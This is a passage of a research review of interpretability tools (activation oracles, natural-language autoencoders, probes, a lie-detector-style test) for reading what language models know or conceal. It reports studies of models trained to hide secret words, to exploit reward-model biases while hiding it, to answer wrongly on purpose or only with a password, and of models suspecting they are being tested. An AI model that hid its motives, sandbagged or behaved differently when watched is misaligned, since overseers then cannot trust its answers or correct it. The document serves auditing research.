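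Oracles for three openly available models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These numbers are low, but the facts weren't in the prompt and the oracles had never learned them. The targets' own knowledge was also patchy. They answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

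Better evidence comes from models trained to withhold information. For a game called Taboo, researchers train a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran a larger version with 20 secret words and four oracles. They took activations from the end of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the target had written any hints. The text was the same for every secret word, so an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in twenty. The oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when they wrote their answers freely, and 53% to 65% of the time when they scored all 20 candidate words.

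Here, the oracles must have got the word from the target, because recovering the text wouldn't have revealed it and the oracles had no knowledge of their own about which word a particular target was hiding. The claim that verbalizers only repeat what they already know is therefore too strong. Li and colleagues tested earlier verbalizers, and more varied training seems to have made a real difference.

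Similar evidence exists for autoencoders. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to play Taboo. The autoencoder's descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the models.

It is less clear how well this success carries over to what a model learns in ordinary training, because training a model on one secret may leave an unusually strong trace in its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by making ordinary conversations 90% of the Taboo training data, but they still describe their test models as simplified and narrow.

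A mismatch of knowledge between the target and the decoder also can't show which of them drew a conclusion. Anthropic's summary of the work on activation oracles gives the example of a target model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer from these clues that the user is Irish, but it would be wrong to say that the target believed it.

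### An audit in which both models knew the secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

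An AI agent then investigated the model. With an autoencoder, it could discover the motive without access to the training data. The researchers hadn't reliably seen this with earlier tools. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

This is impressive as an audit, but it doesn't test mismatched knowledge, because the researchers started the autoencoder from the hidden-motive model itself. The verbalizer had therefore learned about the Oxford study too. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret the result as training that brought out the model's latent knowledge. An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever learned about such biases may not care whether the answer came from an activation or from the verbalizer's copy of the weights. But the source is crucial if the auditor wants to know whether the model was thinking about reward models when it added chocolate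 to a recipe, because a verbalizer that knows about the study could connect chocolate with reward models by itself.

Starting the verbalizer from a copy of the model saved before training on the documents would have removed this problem. An auditor of a real model can do the same only if an earlier copy exists and its activations are similar enough to the current model's for the verbalizer to work.

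### Reading a suspicion that nobody can check

Researchers can't plant a suspicion of being tested in a model as precisely as they can plant a secret word, and they can't observe whether the model has that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the circumstances in three ways that should raise or lower Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion, and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions changed to match.

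They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and used a language model to judge whether any description referred to a test. One such description was enough to count the whole transcript as "aware". Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

**Tests and ordinary use.** The researchers compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The model counted as aware of a possible test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%). The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned in its own text that it might be in a test.

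On all six evaluations in the main experiment, adding a direction for being tested to the model's activations raised the rate of awareness, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate of awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

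These results agree with each other but don't rule out a simpler explanation. A verbalizer could recognise a chemistry exam from the activations and add that such questions are used to test AI models, even if the target had made no such connection. Rewriting the question as a friendly message would then lower the rate too. The two coding transcripts that counted as aware give some reason to worry about this. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the verbalizer had apparently picked up that topic, which need not have made the model suspicious.

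Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. But the steering direction came from two matched prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. A verbalizer that detects the idea of testing would respond to this direction whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

The 4% rate is also an imprecise baseline. With only 50 transcripts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use. Taking 50 descriptions from each transcript also magnifies the effect of rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware.

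The method can also miss suspicion. In one evaluation, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and its responses mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even next to the words where the model expressed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, which seems right. Even then, a difference between two evaluations might come from the topics of their prompts.

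### Confabulation

Autoencoders often produce fluent false statements, or confabulations, about the text the target was reading. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes.

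In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for openly available models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

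An unsupported claim can still be true, because a description may predict what comes next, which the earlier text can't confirm. Given only the descriptions, another language model answered about 79% to 86% of questions about the texts correctly and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal from a description even when most of its claims are unsupported.

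Users can check a decoder's claims about the text by reading the text, but they can't check claims such as "the model suspects a trick" this way, and those are usually the claims they care about. Frequent errors about the text are a reason to doubt the other claims too, although the two error rates may differ.

### Why reconstruction is a weak check

If true claims help the reconstructor recover the activation and false ones do not, the reconstructor could be used to catch false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

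Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false alternatives and measured whether reconstruction got worse. For one released autoencoder, reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that the activations did contain. But reconstruction seems to depend mostly on a description's gist, so it can score well even if many of its details are wrong.

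A false claim can also help reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a key. The reconstructor, which trains alongside it, can learn that "mirror" means a key and recover the activation perfectly. Dingeto found such private codes in all five ordinary training runs on small artificial worlds whose contents were known exactly. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that hadn't trained with the verbalizer, reconstruction depended much less on the false words but still depended on the true ones.

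Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against codes like "mirror", because the French description would still mention a mirror.

Some true information earns no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so any guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the description. They developed a different training method that can reward such information. It produced fewer writing defects and limited the growth of confabulation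 while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. A street address, for example, identifies a house without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from a closely related method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

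### Questions as cues

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. Asking an oracle "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer that the oracle could give without using the activations. An autoencoder always gets the same general request to describe an activation, so if its description mentions Russian, the request didn't suggest it.

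Their best example comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka. Nobody would have known to ask an oracle about the user's native language. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

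Oracles seem sensitive to the questions they are asked. Rewording a question changed scores by up to ten percentage points in the oracles the researchers trained themselves. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. In the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, oracles often answered "What is the secret word in this text?" with "secret".

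But removing the question doesn't remove every cue, because the warm start taught the verbalizer what sort of thing to mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Claude guessed what a model might be thinking for about 500,000 snippets of text. If Claude tended to connect exam questions with AI benchmarks, the verbalizer could have learned to do so too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions suggested answers to Claude and introduced unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, hoping this would make the biases less harmful, but didn't carefully study whether it did.

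Later training doesn't necessarily remove such habits. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings lasted throughout training. Lek and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility. The reconstruction score therefore can't show whether training has removed a bias.

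The auditor's question can also affect the result later, when researchers analyze the descriptions. To measure suspicion of tests, the researchers collected 50 descriptions from each transcript and had a language model search them for references to testing. They didn't give the verbalizer their question, which is a real advantage. But from descriptions that included many false details, they counted only what was relevant to that question.

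An unprompted description is most convincing when it is specific, unexpected and later confirmed by other evidence, as in the Russian case. It is much less convincing when the warm start could have trained the verbalizer to produce the same description for any similar text. Descriptions of a model suspecting a test are closer to the second case, because both people and language models readily associate exam questions with tests.

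Cues in a question do little harm if researchers ask the same question about activations that should give different answers. In the secret-word experiment, the oracle got the same questions and the same candidates for all 20 words, so the wording couldn't explain why it chose "moon" for one model and "leaf" for another. A list of candidates is a stronger cue than an ordinary question, but it improved accuracy without making the source of the answers less clear. Careful comparisons therefore protect against cueing better than avoiding questions does, but researchers have to know what to ask.

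### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

A verbalizer can also fail to report information that is in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. They found that training an oracle on the model hiding a particular word, such as "leaf", made it worse at finding that word, though they had expected it might become especially good at it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word.

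A linear probe could still read the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, so the information was still there. Removing the effects of oracle training from some of the middle layers also made the oracle more likely to produce the word. The oracle had apparently learned not to report it. This is probably because the word left a trace in all of the oracle's training activations but was hardly ever the right answer to a training question, so ignoring the trace did no harm.

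Such blind spots could be a serious problem for safety audits. If a model suspected it was being tested in nearly every conversation, an oracle trained on its activations might learn to ignore that suspicion. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, so nobody knows how common these blind spots are. Comparing oracles trained on different versions of a model is one way to look for them.

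Oracles' stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Torrielli and colleagues prompted four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One gave "100" almost every time, and across the four, the AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was between 0.40 and 0.53. Repeating the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.89. The oracle's relative scores for a list of candidate answers did better still, at 0.92 to 0.96, but an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have such a list.

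Many answers are too vague to be right or wrong. Torrielli and colleagues cite tests by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the oracles' free answers on safety-related tasks were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, gave the oracles activations from more layers, and changed how they inserted the activations. These changes made the oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

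More training doesn't always improve autoencoders either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether autoencoders could reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint had misled a model, and catch a fabrication that the model didn't admit. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some later fell. Letting the autoencoders use activations from several layers and tokens reduced the number of false claims and improved the results.

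Verbalizers may also add little when the model has written out its reasoning. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model read a transcript and predicted how the target model would behave if some detail were different. It could consult an activation oracle, an autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times before answering. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), these tools gave no insight beyond the target's written reasoning.

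## Comparing the decoder with what the model already outputs

A decoder tells us something new about a model only if it recovers more than we could learn from the model's outputs. Researchers call this extra information "hidden knowledge". How much of it they find depends on what they count as an output. The weakest comparison uses only the answer the model gives. But the model also computes a probability for every possible answer, and those probabilities can reveal much more.

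### The scores behind an answer

When a model answers YES or NO, the answer shows only which of the two had the higher score. The output margin also shows by how much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define it as

margin = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where each P adds up the probabilities of every wording that counts as that answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.1. The margin is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A researcher who forgot the lower-case "yes" would get 1.8, so the margin depends partly on which wordings the researcher includes.

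The margin indicates which answer the model is about to give, and that answer may be false. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen model write a few lines of working before each verdict. On average, the margin settled on the eventual verdict 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared, and this could happen even when the verdict was wrong. But if margins tend to be higher for true statements than for false ones, they contain information about truth that the answers alone may not show.

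### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a formal measure. They take a question with several candidate answers, some correct and some incorrect, and use a scoring method to give each candidate a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

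An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method's average K is higher than every external method's by a statistically significant amount.

Their internal method was a linear probe trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to other questions. One external method was the probability that the model would generate the candidate answer, and another adjusted this probability for length. For a third, P(True), they showed the model the question and the candidate, asked whether the candidate was correct, and used the probability that the model would say it was.

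One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidates below are correct, which gives eight pairs.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
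| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the others, so its K is perfect. It gives every candidate less than 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected all six, but K depends only on the ranking. The correct answers are also the only candidates that share a word with the question, so a probe that detected this cue would also get a perfect K.

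The full study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model judge them. If the samples didn't include the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidates.

The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of fact. P(True) was always the best external method, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms (as 0.7 is to 0.5, for example). The gap averaged 57% for the Gemma model but only 14% for the Llama model.

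On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose answers brought a smaller gain. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% when picking the most probable sampled answer and 23.7% when picking the one the probe ranked highest.

The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but researchers can test only a few. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external methods had no training. Those questions were about other facts, so the probe couldn't have learned from them who married whom. But it could have learned how to weigh the evidence in the activations, or what correct answers tend to look like. A classifier trained on the output probabilities would be a fairer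 comparison.

### The model that always answered YES

The small model that answered YES to every logic problem has 0.6 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues ranked the problems by the model's output margin, without a probe or any training, and got an AUC of 0.887. The probe's AUC on the same problems was 0.964. The margin's improvement over chance is more than 80% as large as the probe's, so the probe's score on its own can overstate how much of the model's knowledge is hidden.

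A model can rank conclusions well and still answer YES every time. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6, 5 and 3, and three foils have margins of 4, 2 and 1. The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it answers YES to all six and is right about three. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairings of a valid conclusion with a foil, so the AUC is 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.5 changes the answers for the foils at 2 and 1 to NO, which makes five of the six answers correct.

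The real margins were also all positive and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. When Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold and tested it on logical structures they hadn't used to choose it, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same result without labels by setting the threshold so that half the answers were YES, although this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

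Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about the same amount, to 81.4%. The examples left the model's ranking of the problems largely unchanged and moved the average margin almost exactly to the threshold, which suggests that they didn't teach the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve, probably because the model did extra computation.

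Larger models had much less need of a new threshold:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

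The largest model did worse than the middle one on free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who compared the probe only with the free answers would have concluded that hidden knowledge increased between 4 and 8 billion parameters, when the larger model had failed to follow the answer format.

The probe's remaining advantage is small, and at 8 billion parameters its confidence interval barely excludes zero. It may still be useful, because the probe was right about 63% of the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. But the probe was trained on labelled data, unlike the margin, so we can't be sure that all of this advantage comes from knowledge the model failed to express.

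### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between probe and margin to diagnose why a model's answers contain no useful information:

| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks cases well | ranks cases well | a new threshold |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks cases well | reading the activations |
| Undetected | near chance | near chance | none that this probe can offer |

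"Concealed" here doesn't imply that the model is trying to hide anything. The small model's failure on the logic problems was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. "Undetected" is a better word than "absent", because a linear probe can miss information that is present.

A badly chosen prompt can make information look more hidden than it is. The researchers tried different phrasings, answer words and option orders on five models. When the answers were words with a relevant meaning, accuracy depended mostly on how far the margins were from the threshold. When the answers were arbitrary letters, the margin's AUC for the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 in one case, meaning the margin ranked the problems almost perfectly backwards. The information had therefore reached the output, but the model had attached it to the wrong letters. A researcher who tried only that prompt might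 have concluded that the probe had found information missing from the outputs.

Plausibility partly predicted the answers to the logic problems, so Villuri and colleagues built a second task without this cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no information about the answer. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUC of exactly 0.5.

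The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70. The probe's advantage of 0.118 on these shorter paths is larger than its advantage of 0.076 on the logic problems, which suggests that when a model has only partly worked out an answer, its outputs can omit a good deal of what a probe can decode.

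### Answers that look wrong

Most earlier studies had models write answers rather than judge proposed ones. The wording of a written answer may show whether it is right, so Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions of logic problems. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of each answer, such as length, format and completeness.

With answers labelled by keyword matching, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 on new material and the probe had 0.856. With more careful labels from two strong language models, the visible features beat the probe by 12 to 13 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. This happened because the tested models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be spotted in the text without activations.

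Another problem with the keyword labels is that they depend on an answer's wording, so any decoder that picks up wording can predict them, even if they measure correctness poorly. Under the strict standard, the share of answers labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5% when the judges' labels replaced the keyword labels.

A probe can also predict errors before the model has written anything, but it may only be detecting hard questions. A baseline that used four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted errors better than every probe that used activations from before the answer.

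### What remains of the earlier claims

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is right for their logic problems, and it is a good objection to any study that compared a probe only with the model's final answers. But their experiments don't show that the conclusion holds for the earlier studies in general, which used different tasks and often looked at output scores.

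Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already raised doubts about this comparison in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They found that probes on two older models were more accurate than the models' answers on three datasets, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 20. Much of the difference arose because the probes were better calibrated when the answer was uncertain. On two of the datasets, the probe was rarely confidently right while the model was confidently wrong.

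Liu and colleagues also pointed out that the probes had learned from many examples while the models had seen none. When they trained one of the models on the same kind of task, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third. Training can add abilities as well as reveal them, so this result doesn't prove that the original outputs contained everything the probe found. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, a 2024 study of older models, reports that fine-tuning and calibration improved the models' answers but left them less accurate than the probe.

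*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared output scores with probes trained to detect a model's errors. The probes read the activation at the token containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For a Mistral model answering trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best output score. But on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, the probes rarely did better than output scores alone. This suggests that much of what had looked like a general signal of truth in the activations was already available in the outputs.

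Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to pick one of 30 answers the model had written to the same question. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They compared the probe with the model's ordinary answer, a random choice and a majority vote, none of which uses the output scores. In a later study, Gekhman and colleagues included choosing the most probable answer as one baseline, and it achieved almost half of the probe's improvement.

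A bad threshold can't explain the 40% gap in K, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order, and therefore K, unchanged. The gap should therefore be compared with the probe's advantage over the margin in ranking. For the 8-billion-parameter model on logic problems, this advantage was less than 1% in relative terms, compared with 14% to 57% for models of similar size on factual questions. K measures the ranking of answers to one question, while the AUC measures the ranking of different problems, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

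The difference between the tasks may explain much of this. A logic problem gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, and the larger models solved nearly all of them. Naming an obscure singer's record label requires the model to retrieve a fact from its weights, and it may recognise the right name without being able to produce it. P(True) should help because it only requires the model to recognise an answer. P(True) did much better than the probability of generating the answer and accounts for the Llama model's small gap, but the probe still did better.

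A different prompt may also bring out facts that seem hidden. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when asked in other ways, they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through activations.

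*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before answering also helped models recall many more simple facts, partly because they wrote down related facts first. Even repeating "Let me think." many times in place of the reasoning raised one Gemini model's accuracy on a set of hard questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. These gains show that a wrong first answer is poor evidence of ignorance, but the model may have retrieved the right answer during the extra computation rather than having it in its activations from the start.

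The comparison also depends on how many output scores are used. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked questions such as whether it contained a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information relevant to the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. As the researchers used more of the model's highest scores, they could also predict the sphere's size and material, which they hadn't asked about.

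If researchers used the scores for the whole vocabulary, there might be no hidden knowledge at the last layer. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, and a typical model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in that activation. Someone who had all the scores and the weights could therefore usually solve for the activation. Whether knowledge counts as hidden thus depends on which outputs are used and how they are read. An auditor who can see only a model's answers has more to gain from a probe than one who can see its scores.

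Another baseline tests whether the information is specific to the target model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains classifiers to predict whether a model will answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or a different model's. Overall, the model's own activations gave no real advantage, presumably because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. They did give an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, but none in mathematics. So a probe that predicts a model's errors may largely be measuring how difficult the questions are, though for facts, a small part of the information seems to be available only from the model's own activations.

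### The Concealed Information Test

Nobody had trained or told these models to give wrong answers. If someone has, the comparison changes because the model's outputs may be misleading about what it knows. Forensic psychologists have a similar problem with suspects who won't say what they know.

Their Concealed Information Test, which goes back to work by David Lykken in 1959, looks for recognition instead of a confession. Suppose only the thief and the police know that the stolen item was a watch. An examiner mentions a ring, a camera, a watch, a laptop and a necklace, and measures how strongly the suspect's body responds to each, for example by changes in the skin. An innocent suspect would respond most to the watch about one time in five, by chance. On four such questions, they would respond most to the true detail every time about once in 625. The test fails if the suspect read about the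 watch in a newspaper, since recognising a detail doesn't show how someone learned it.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this test to activations. The true detail becomes the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the decoys become the wrong options. For each option, Dingeto records the activation *x* at its last token. On questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, he calculates a direction called the item contrast:

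w = average over questions of (x for the correct option − average x of the wrong options).

For a new question, the method scores each option as w · x, where x is the option's activation, and takes the highest-scoring option to be the one the model recognises as correct. Suppose an activation had two numbers, and the correct options differed from the wrong ones by (2, 0) on average, so that w = (2, 0). If the four options of a new question have activations (1, 4), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2), their scores are 2, 4, 0 and 2, and the method picks the second option. Anything that all the options of a question share, such as its topic, cancels out when the wrong options' activations are subtracted from the correct option's to compute w.

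The method needs little training data. Ten questions were enough for an accuracy of 0.82 on one model. Dingeto calls it "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model or collection of true statements, but the standard version uses the correct answers to the questions it learns from. A version that finds the direction without labels did almost as well.

### Questions the model never knew

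Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly and used the item contrast to find the answers they were concealing. The method's accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87. Random guessing among four options would give 0.25, but Dingeto used a better baseline, the method's accuracy on questions the model gets wrong even when it answers honestly. That accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.40.

The unknown-item baseline tests the method on questions the model doesn't know, much as an examiner might test an innocent suspect. If the method succeeded because correct options were usually longer, or because the decoder worked out the answers itself, it should also succeed on these questions. Its low accuracy on them is good evidence that its success elsewhere depends on the model.

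The two groups of questions can still differ in other ways. If a model picks whichever option sounds most plausible, it will "know" the questions whose correct option sounds plausible, and a decoder that detects plausibility will do well on those same questions. A separate control makes this less worrying. For one model trained to hide its answers, the item contrast found 82% of them, while a decoder given only the text of the options found 30%.

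### Reading the output and negating it

A decoder can appear to detect what a lying model knows when it only detects the false answer the model is about to give. Suppose a question has two options and the model always picks the wrong one. A probe that detects which option the model is about to pick can output the other option and be right every time. Dingeto found that a probe on such a two-option task scored 0.985.

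This is a serious danger because what a model will say may be easier to decode than what it knows. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) compares probes for whether a model knows a mathematical problem is solvable with probes for whether it says so. The probes for what the model says had higher AUCs in every model.

Dingeto controlled for this in two ways. The first was to use more than two options. With four, a decoder that can only rule out the model's wrong answer has to guess among the other three, so it would be right only a third of the time. The second was to train the decoder on honest answers and test it on dishonest ones. In honest answers, the model's pick is also the correct option, so the decoder could learn to detect either the pick or the model's recognition of the correct option. When the model lies, the decoder will still choose the correct option if it learned to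 detect recognition, but not if it learned to detect the pick.

Under this test, the probe that had scored 0.985 fell to chance, while the item contrast still worked. Adding the item-contrast direction to a wrong option's activations also made models somewhat more likely to pick that option. The test rules out a decoder that merely negates the output, but it doesn't show that the model believes the option it recognises, because a model could recognise the answer exam writers expect without accepting it.

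### Withheld and unlearned answers

A model may give a wrong answer because it is withholding the right one or because it no longer has it. Developers sometimes use a procedure called unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and they need to know whether the knowledge is gone. Dingeto counts an answer as withheld if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without further training.

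He compared models that withheld answers with models that had gone through unlearning. Some withheld answers because of their training, including one that needed a password to answer. Another had undergone circuit-breaking, a safety method meant to stop a model from producing certain content.

| Model | Accuracy of the item contrast | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
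| Gemma, locked with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma, after circuit-breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma, after unlearning | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen, after unlearning biology | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

The contrast was less clear in a third model, where accuracy fell only to 0.46 or 0.51, from 0.91, depending on the unlearning method. Unlearning also affected subjects it was supposed to leave alone. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

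A high reading after unlearning would be good evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a low reading is weaker evidence that it is gone. The unlearning method used for both results in the table disrupts the model's activations on the forgotten subject, which are the same activations the item contrast reads. The facts might still be in the weights, and other researchers have restored much of the lost ability with a little further training. A low reading also doesn't show whether the model lost a fact or never learned it.

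Dingeto also tested whether activations reveal more than outputs when a model withholds answers. The task was to distinguish questions where the model hid a known answer from questions it couldn't answer. For the password-locked model, the activations gave an AUC of 0.89 and the output probabilities gave 0.85. For the model with circuit-breaking, the activations gave 0.85 and the output probabilities gave 0.86. Combining the two worked best for both models. Both gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which was already a sign in the outputs that they might be withholding something.

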